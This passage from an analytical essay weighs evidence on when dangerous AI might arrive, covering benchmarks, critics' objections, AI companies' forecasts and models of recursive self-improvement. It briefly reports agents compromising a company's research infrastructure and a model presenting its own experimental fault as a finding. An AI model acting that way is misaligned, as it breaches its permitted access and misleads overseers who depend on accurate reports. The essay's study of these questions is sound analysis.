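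Both are Millennium Prize problems, and AI solved them more than two decades earlier than researchers predicted in the 2023 survey. These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written. They are weaker evidence about abilities in general, because mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check whether an answer is correct.

The Remote Labor Index covers messier work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture and video. An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Almost half of the failures were of poor quality, and about a third were unfinished. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored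 41.3%, compared with about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The scores also illustrate Lewis's objection. The rises from 2.5% to 21% and from 21% to 41% are about the same size in percentage points, but the ratio of successes to failures grew tenfold in the first and less than threefold in the second. Whether progress sped up or slowed down therefore depends on the scale, and the data give no basis for choosing one. On any scale, agents went from failing at almost all of this work to matching professionals on two projects in five.

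Epoch AI's staff got less impressive results when they tested models on their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met the standard.

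The two results are compatible. A freelance client has to write a brief that an outsider can follow, and the index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Much of what Epoch's employees know about their work has never been written in a brief. A threshold also hides progress until a model crosses it. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time.

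### The abilities that critics said were missing

Several critics think that language models lack some ability that intelligence requires and more scale can't supply. Dung replies that current models already have versions of most of these abilities. That was a bold claim in 2023, and the evidence for each ability has changed since.

*Compositionality* is the ability to understand or build new things by combining familiar parts. Lake and colleagues (2017) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that neural networks lacked it, and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, made the same complaint. It is hard to explain how models could produce a 17-million-line proof that passes a computer's check without this ability. The remaining objection is about how models combine parts, since they may still need to write out steps that a person could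 combine at a glance.

*Generality* is harder to judge. Dentella and colleagues (2023) argued that models are insensitive to meaning, citing their mistakes with uncommon kinds of sentence. Few people would now base that argument on grammar. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer, and thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. Mollick thinks the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2023) and Marcus also doubted that language models have *causal models* of the world, which would let them explain events as well as predict them. Dung pointed to preliminary evidence that they do, such as a small network trained only on lists of moves in the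 board game Othello. Researchers found that it kept track of the board internally, and that altering this record changed the moves it predicted. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules by trying things. But when Epoch's staff asked it to run a pilot experiment, it set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. This is the kind of causal mistake the critics had in mind, although human scientists also mistake faults in their equipment for discoveries.

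The complaint about *learning from little data* has held up best. Lake and colleagues compared people with a network that learned video games. At one game, people did better after two hours of practice than the network did after more than 900 hours. Language models have the same weakness in training: GPT-3 was trained on thousands of times more text than a child hears. Dung replies that it is unclear how to compare the two, because a child also takes in many sights and sounds, and that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples. The paper Dung cites for the objection, by Chen and colleagues, actually describes a language model learning to write from only 200 examples. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also support Dung here, but Epoch's graphics test supports the critics, because Fable 5.1 saw many examples of the house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

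Cappelen and colleagues, citing Marcus, singled out the ability to plan over the long term. Models' time horizons have grown from minutes to more than a day, which is strong evidence that they can acquire this ability. Whether they ever learn to plan for a year may also matter less than it seems because, as Cotra points out, people rarely carry out a year-long project as one task, and instead split it into pieces for different people. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to run much longer projects by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

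Dung concludes that the critics now have the burden of proof, and should specify which capacities models lack and why further scaling is unlikely to provide them. Cappelen and colleagues likewise intend their list of survival stories to put the burden on people who doubt the risk. This demand is fair to someone who asserts that language models will never reach AGI, but not to someone who has no firm view. Dung's first premise also needs support. Researchers' failure to find an obstacle is evidence that none exists only if they would probably have found one by now.

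Critics have named particular abilities that language models lacked, and models then acquired several of them, so the next such claim deserves less trust. But each ability that models gain drops off the critics' list, and those that remain are probably harder than average.

### Does reinforcement learning support the scaling claim?

Much of the recent progress came from methods other than the scaling Dung described. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They have also trained models to reason at length before answering, which uses more compute each time the model runs, whereas Dung counted only training compute.

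The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. That month, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt 2025) reported that progress had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps, despite several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and a great expansion of reinforcement learning.

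Dung allows for this in a footnote. Reinforcement learning is older than language models, so using it on them is hardly a conceptual breakthrough, and its results also improve with more compute. If the claim is that current methods can lead to AGI with moderate adjustments, the progress since 2023 supports it. But the argument for that claim has changed. Dung's first step was persuasive because developers trained models only to predict text, and the models improved at nearly everything without anyone choosing what they should learn. Reinforcement learning works best on problems with answers that a computer can check, so its successes are weaker evidence that models will improve at other tasks.

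The available comparisons fit this worry. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work. On test design, METR rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones "borderline above the bar", which suggests that a design could clear the bar without being useful. METR has also found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting points. Some of the recent fast progress may be temporary, because developers can raise reinforcement learning's share of their compute quickly only while that share is small.

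If models continue to improve most at checkable work, their progress will be better evidence that PAI will arrive than that AGI will. That helps Dung's first premise. Mathematics has checkable answers, and so does much of hacking, since a break-in either works or fails. In parts of mathematics, models may already be superior to humans. But mathematical ability isn't enough to defeat humanity. A system would also need to deceive people, hold on to resources and adapt when its opponents respond, and none of the tests above measures these abilities.

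## What do AI companies' own forecasts add?

The companies that train the leading models can test them before anyone else, so outsiders might learn something from their expectations that they can't learn from benchmarks. In a footnote, Bales and colleagues quote two companies to show that some explicitly aim at human-level AI. DeepMind said its long-term aim was to "solve intelligence" by developing AGI, and OpenAI said it believed its research would "eventually lead to artificial general intelligence". The quotations support little more than the claim that some companies have this aim, and neither includes a date.

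AI companies' aims support Dung's second premise, that someone will build dangerous AI if people can, rather than the first, which already assumes enough effort. Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from lead, but their effort was no evidence that they were getting close.

Predictions that give a date are more useful, since they can turn out to be wrong. Companies also publish measurements of their internal progress, such as how much work their staff hand over to AI agents.

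Scholars sometimes repeat company leaders' dates for AGI without the details needed to interpret them. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, list such dates in a table of predictions by "leading AI experts". The table has no column for what each person meant by AGI, how confident they were or what they stood to gain. For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, it gives 2026–2027. But Fortune (2025) quoted Amodei as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", which is an earliest date, not a best guess. According to Frontier Voices' *Predictions*, an anonymous online summary, Amodei is 90% confident that AI will match human cognition within ten years, and has a "hunch" that it could take only one or two. Only the ten-year forecast has a probability attached, and it is soon enough for any version of the arrival premise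 that allows decades.

### Predictions that have come due

In August 2023 Amodei said that "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. The three years ended in August 2026. A few weeks later OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but GPT-6 Astra failed most freelance projects. Amodei's prediction didn't define "human-level", so whether these results qualify depends on the definition used.

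Amodei's next prediction was easier to check. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". The blogger jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged this false in the relevant sense, though commenters disagreed about what that sense was. A simple script can inflate the natural measure, lines of code, by printing useless ones, and Amodei had been talking about jobs. jessicata preferred to count code that large technology companies had adopted, and expected that AI had written less than 90% of it. One commenter linked to an analysis that found the prediction false even at Anthropic. The miss is significant because a company's inside knowledge should help most with a six-month forecast about its own main product.

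The forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also early. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes his January 2025 prediction that during the year "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that at the start of 2026 even the median member of its own research staff used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, agents in the research division were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. If Altman meant this kind of change, it came several months late.

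OpenAI underestimated AI's progress in scientific discovery, so companies do not always exaggerate. In November 2025, OpenAI forecast in *AI progress and recommendations* that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and it was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, it announced the Navier–Stokes result.

OpenAI also claims one clear success. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have an automated research intern by the following September. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had one. By the company's definition, such an intern can complete clearly specified pieces of research while people direct the work, and some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI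 Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result itself.

OpenAI probably met its goal in the modest sense it had defined, but its own data are mixed. Success rates rose between January and July, but an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, though he was speaking at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting. The best outside support is METR's 27-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate, which is a little over three working days, though that figure dates from November.

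Internal measurements of this kind record activity better than progress. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. But an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. They also found that people had become the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

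jessicata concluded that predictions about 2025, most of them by people outside these three companies, had mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who make bold short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Time adds a second bias. The only predictions that have come due are those with near dates, so the ones we can score are bolder than the average forecast.

### Predictions still open

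The table gives some predictions whose deadlines have not passed. They come from jessicata's collection, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), OpenAI's announcement about the research intern, and Ainauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*, which summarises forecasts that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made in May 2026. Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg is one of its co-founders.

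| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | early 2027 | jessicata |
| Clark, 2026 | AI and humans together make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months | May 2027 | Ainauten |
| Amodei, 2025 | in "two or three years", models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything" | January 2028 | Axios |
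| OpenAI, 2026 | "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI |
| Legg, 2025 | "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years" | 2028 | jessicata |
| Clark, 2026 | AI able to design its own successors | end of 2028 | Ainauten |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | jessicata |
| Hassabis, 2025 | AGI "probably a handful of years away" | about 2030 | Axios |

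Anthropic's prediction has the earliest deadline. The company used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines, use every interface available to someone working on a computer, reason through tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and interact with the physical world. A commenter on jessicata's post noted that this claims less than it seems to, because a prize-winning discovery takes years and the prediction covers only what a laureate could do in days or weeks. AI has arguably exceeded that standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown the same for most disciplines. In November 2026, some of the best models available failed to satisfy Epoch AI's staff.

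Several of the other forecasts will be hard to score. Nobel committees usually reward work many years after its publication, so we won't be able to tell in May 2027 whether Clark's first prediction came true. And if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that won't refute Legg's 50% estimate.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* dismissed forecasts by the heads of AI companies, as they would those of car company executives, but thought employees speaking off the record would be useful, though still biased, witnesses. Anthropic has done something similar by polling its employees, although the company ran the poll and published the results itself.

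In August 2026 the company asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

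Differences in method don't explain the gap between staff and the public. In *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, Park (2026) explains that the public could answer "don't know" but staff could not. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public did so, and the analysis left them out. If we counted them all as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the public's 39% would fall to between 31% and 34%, widening the gap. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the public's figure rose to 44%.

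The two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do, but the staff expected it to improve faster. They may know something that the public doesn't, but people who expect rapid progress also have more reason to join Anthropic. The poll covered every department, and an employee in sales or law may know little more about the next model than an attentive customer does. Comparing the opinions of Anthropic's researchers with those of researchers elsewhere, or with their own opinions before they were hired, would better show what inside knowledge adds.

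The report stresses that the employees' answers are not company forecasts. Still, Anthropic published them on 16 October and began presenting its shares to investors on 10 November (Anthropic, *Announcements*). By the end of November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion.

### How much is a company's word worth?

Companies have private information. OpenAI, for example, was running experiments on its Astra models in July 2026, before the public could use GPT-6 Astra. But a head start of a few months is a small advantage in forecasting decades, and the companies have an obvious interest in what they predict. Fortune reported in 2025 that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

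Bayes' theorem shows how much this interest matters. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that AGI will arrive within a few years, and $A$ a company's announcement that it will. Then

$$P(S \mid A)=\frac{P(A \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(A \mid S)\,P(S)+P(A \mid \text{not-}S)\,P(\text{not-}S)}$$

Suppose the company would make the announcement with a probability of 0.95 if AGI were near and, because investors like to hear it, 0.80 if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI was near should then raise that to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.400), or about 54%. The company may be sincere, but its announcement is weak evidence because it would probably have made it even if AGI weren't near.

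It would be much more informative if the same company made no such announcement. The probability of silence is 0.05 if AGI is near and 0.20 if it isn't, so a 50% estimate that AGI is near would fall to 20%.

Repeated announcements of this kind add little evidence because they are far from independent. The companies have the same incentives and compete for the same investors. If ten such announcements were independent, together they would raise a probability of 50% to about 85%.

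Evidence raises the probability that AGI is near by more when it would be much less likely if AGI were far away, even if it is unlikely in both cases. The first row below repeats the example, and the other figures are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it isn't | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company announces that AGI is near | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |
| Outsiders confirm a precise and surprising prediction | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
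| Company gives up large profits to prepare for AGI | 0.20 | 0.04 | 83% |

Real cases are harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The company gave up training time, but one that thought AGI was decades away might also stop to repair its security. In August, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. The computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models offset about 85% of that reduction, so the company lost less than the 59% drop suggests. The episode is better evidence that current models are good at hacking, one of the domains that count towards PAI, than that AGI is near.

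Companies' warnings are ambiguous evidence too. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to let AI build its own successors safely, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist had warned of the dangers. Such statements invite regulation, which gives companies a reason not to make them, but they also imply that the product is powerful. OpenAI's admission that its agents need a lot of human steering doesn't advertise the product in this way, and it is evidence against an early date for dangerous AI.

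But a low estimate can also serve a company's interest. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. A company that found a higher risk might have to add safeguards or delay a release. We should therefore expect companies to tend to overstate capabilities to investors and understate them in risk reports, and trust their claims more when they run against these incentives.

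Legg's forecast avoids part of the problem. According to Frontier Voices, he has given AGI by 2028 a 50% chance since 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, so he can't have first made the forecast to please the company's investors. The forecast may, however, help to explain why he founded the company.

The arrival premise could hold even if the leaders of AI companies are wrong about the next few years. If a 2025 prediction that AGI was three years away turned out to be wrong by a factor of ten, AGI would arrive in 2055, before both Carlsmith's deadline and Dung's. But the leaders' confidence is poor evidence that AGI will arrive by those deadlines, because a company that says "soon" in 2026 would probably say the same whether AGI was going to arrive in 2060 or in 2110.

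## Do diminishing returns to AI research undermine the premise?

Some of the boldest company forecasts are about AI that improves AI. Clark, for example, predicts that AI will be able to design its own successors by the end of 2028. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

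If AI research has diminishing returns, so that each improvement is harder to find than the last, even very capable machines could make slow progress. Thorstad makes this case in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024).

### What Thorstad rejects

In Thorstad's version of the singularity hypothesis, artificial agents improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them. Chalmers had defined a singularity more loosely, as a rapid rise to far beyond human intelligence, with each generation of systems creating a more intelligent one.

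Sustained acceleration is a strong requirement. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and 20 years if it doubled every two years. Thorstad thinks even exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion, and notes that most models use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

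The arrival premise doesn't require anything like this. If AI reached human level in 2040 and its intelligence then doubled every two years, it would be a thousand times more intelligent by 2060, before both Carlsmith's and Dung's deadlines.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins by arguing that very fast growth rarely lasts, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. World population grew ever faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off. In a working paper with the same title, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis "implausible". In the published version, Thorstad makes the weaker charge that they are "undersupported", but still thinks it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false.

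The central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

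These figures show that a given amount of research achieves less than it used to, but progress need not slow down if the amount of research grows. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold, or only about 7% a year. Over the whole period, effort doubled about four times and capacity about 21 times, which is roughly five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort. AI, unlike crops, can do research on its own improvement. If better chips had also automatically supplied more research on chips, effort would have grown much faster than was needed to keep capacity doubling every two years.

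Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Some parts may have little room for improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so even perfect code would only be twice as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can suddenly start building a thousand times faster.

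But Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI research running at ten times its human pace would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated further. A bottleneck of this kind would therefore prevent a singularity but not necessarily a disaster.

Physical limits are a similar case. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces dangerous heat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Such limits make it nearly certain that growth will end, but we can't infer from them at what level. The human brain shows that physics allows at least human-level intelligence, though particular methods of building AI could stop short of it.

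Thorstad's last reason is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. Thompson and colleagues surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had risen only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says nobody has provided a plausible one.

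The chess result depends on the choice of scale. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord notes is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. Each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

METR's time horizon, published after Thorstad's paper, is a candidate for the measure Thorstad asked for, since it has grown exponentially for years. But Ord warns against treating it as a measure of intelligence. It resembles the time a machine runs between failures. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from little data.

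### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then examines the two leading philosophical arguments for an explosion. Chalmers's argument depends on a "proportionality thesis" that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system 10% more intelligent than its designers can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, the increases compound. In support, Chalmers observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important.

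Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it isn't evidence that the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement. He also objects that intelligence isn't the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and one example could hardly support such a general thesis anyway.

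The thesis also leaves out time. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes about 73 generations, which is 73 years if each takes a year, or about 18 years if each takes three months.

Bostrom's argument uses a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Suppose the system works on improving itself, with optimization power proportional to its intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to $I$, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, the rate is proportional to $I^2$ and growth is hyperbolic.

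Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once engineers had emulated a human brain, they could quickly make the emulation more efficient. They could also train AI on more material, such as the Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence, since humanity already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be enough, or that AI might start improving itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

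Bostrom appeals to the history of computing to show that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall as $1/I$, where $I$ is the system's intelligence. If computing capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of capacity takes less and less effort to add. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, since semiconductor research grew eighteenfold. He also objects that computing capacity isn't intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

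The growth in effort doesn't support this conclusion by itself. The eighteenfold figure is the rise in effort per *doubling* of capacity, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per *unit*. Because chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the industry was adding about three million times as many units of capacity each year by the end as at the start, for eighteen times the effort. Effort per unit had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 100,000, which is not far from what Bostrom assumed.

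Thorstad's conclusion does follow if intelligence rises by only a fixed amount each time capacity doubles. In that case, adding a unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. So the objection to Bostrom depends on whether performance grows much more slowly than computing power, which in turn depends on the scale used to measure performance.

### When would AI research speed itself up?

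One way around the problem is to count research labour instead of measuring intelligence. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher who co-wrote the review by Bales and colleagues, and Tom Davidson did this in a 2025 reply to recent critics of the singularity hypothesis. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which needs strong assumptions about growth, from a weak version, which they argue is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. The speaker in the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

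Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend strong growth with a mathematical model. Models of this type usually start from an equation by the economist Charles Jones, which Ord explains:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of improvement, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The larger $\beta$ is, the faster ideas become harder to find.

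Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

and progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the "returns to research effort", roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

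For example, if $r$ is 2, keeping up the same pace after efficiency doubles takes about 1.4 times as much research effort. But the number of AI researchers has also doubled, so the next doubling takes about 71% as long. If $r$ is 0.5, keeping up the pace takes four times as much effort, so even with twice as many researchers, the next doubling takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that researchers don't duplicate one another's work ($\lambda = 1$).

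| Returns, $r$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 | 24.0 | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.4 years |

Progress accelerates only if returns to AI research exceed 1, but this threshold matters less for the premise that dangerous AI could arrive within decades. With returns of 0.8 there is no explosion, yet software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient within 25 years. Returns would have to be much lower, such as 0.5, to delay such gains beyond 2100.

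The last two values of $r$ are the ends of a range reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns from historical data in three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else limited progress. They stress that the data are limited and the model is highly simplified. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on the reply to the critics.

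Acceleration also requires that chips be the only thing the AI researchers need more of. AI research uses a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Small experiments sometimes predict the results of large ones, but some methods that work at a small scale may fail at a large one.

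Ord identifies another limit, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. The continuous equation allows infinite growth in a finite time, but real improvements come in steps. However large the steps are, progress can't reach infinity by a given date unless the time per step shrinks towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely. Major training runs can take three months or more. If each step improved efficiency by the same factor and couldn't take less than some minimum time, growth would speed up for a while and then become exponential, at a very fast rate. Thorstad is therefore probably right to reject literal hyperbolic growth, but progress could become extremely fast before its growth rate stopped rising.

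### Do copies count as extra researchers?

The model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research labour. A critic of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's draft objected that human colleagues bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI are identical. The critic added that exponential increases in compute have produced only linear gains in language models' accuracy, so there is little reason to expect that doubling compute would double research output.

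Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because copies can work on many tasks in parallel. If a machine duplicated Ava, a talented researcher, the copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and think of new ones. A company that hired more people instead would have to draw on less and less talented candidates. The critic accepted that a few copies of Ava would be nearly as good as the same number of new colleagues, but thought that a company made up only of Avas would have all of her blind spots and nobody to point them out.

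We can represent the disagreement in the model by making research labour proportional to $A^{\gamma}$. Kirk-Giannini is confident that $\gamma$ is about 1. Progress accelerates only if $r$ is greater than $1/\gamma$. If doubling the number of copies increased effective labour by only 41%, $\gamma$ would be 0.5 and $r$ would have to exceed 2, which is more than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. The historical estimates of $r$ already reflect duplicated work among human researchers, so $\gamma$ should count only the additional loss from the copies being alike. The size of that loss is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how AI and human labour combine in research, because we don't understand well how the two differ.

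Two considerations favour Kirk-Giannini. Developers could use the efficiency gains to run better researchers instead of more copies of the same one, so Ord regards models that count only labour as something of a lower bound. The initial increase in researchers could also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches experts at AI research at today's running costs, one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Even if effective labour grew only as the square root of the number of copies, a thousandfold increase in researchers would multiply it by about 32, which would be a large speed-up even if it didn't lead to an explosion.

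### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI's share of the work has grown quickly. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, AI's share of approved code at the company rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The second figure is more relevant but less certain, because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

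Neither share measures how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. An 80% share would make it five times as fast, but the 80% covers only writing code, which is one part of research. AI may also take on work that was never worth a person's time, which raises its share without saving anyone much effort. But it could also speed up the work people still do.

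Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback more directly, by asking how much the productivity of AI research increases when AI's capabilities rise by one point on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The increase has to be at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work that the increase has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow about 2.4-fold at 9% per point and about fourfold at 15%.

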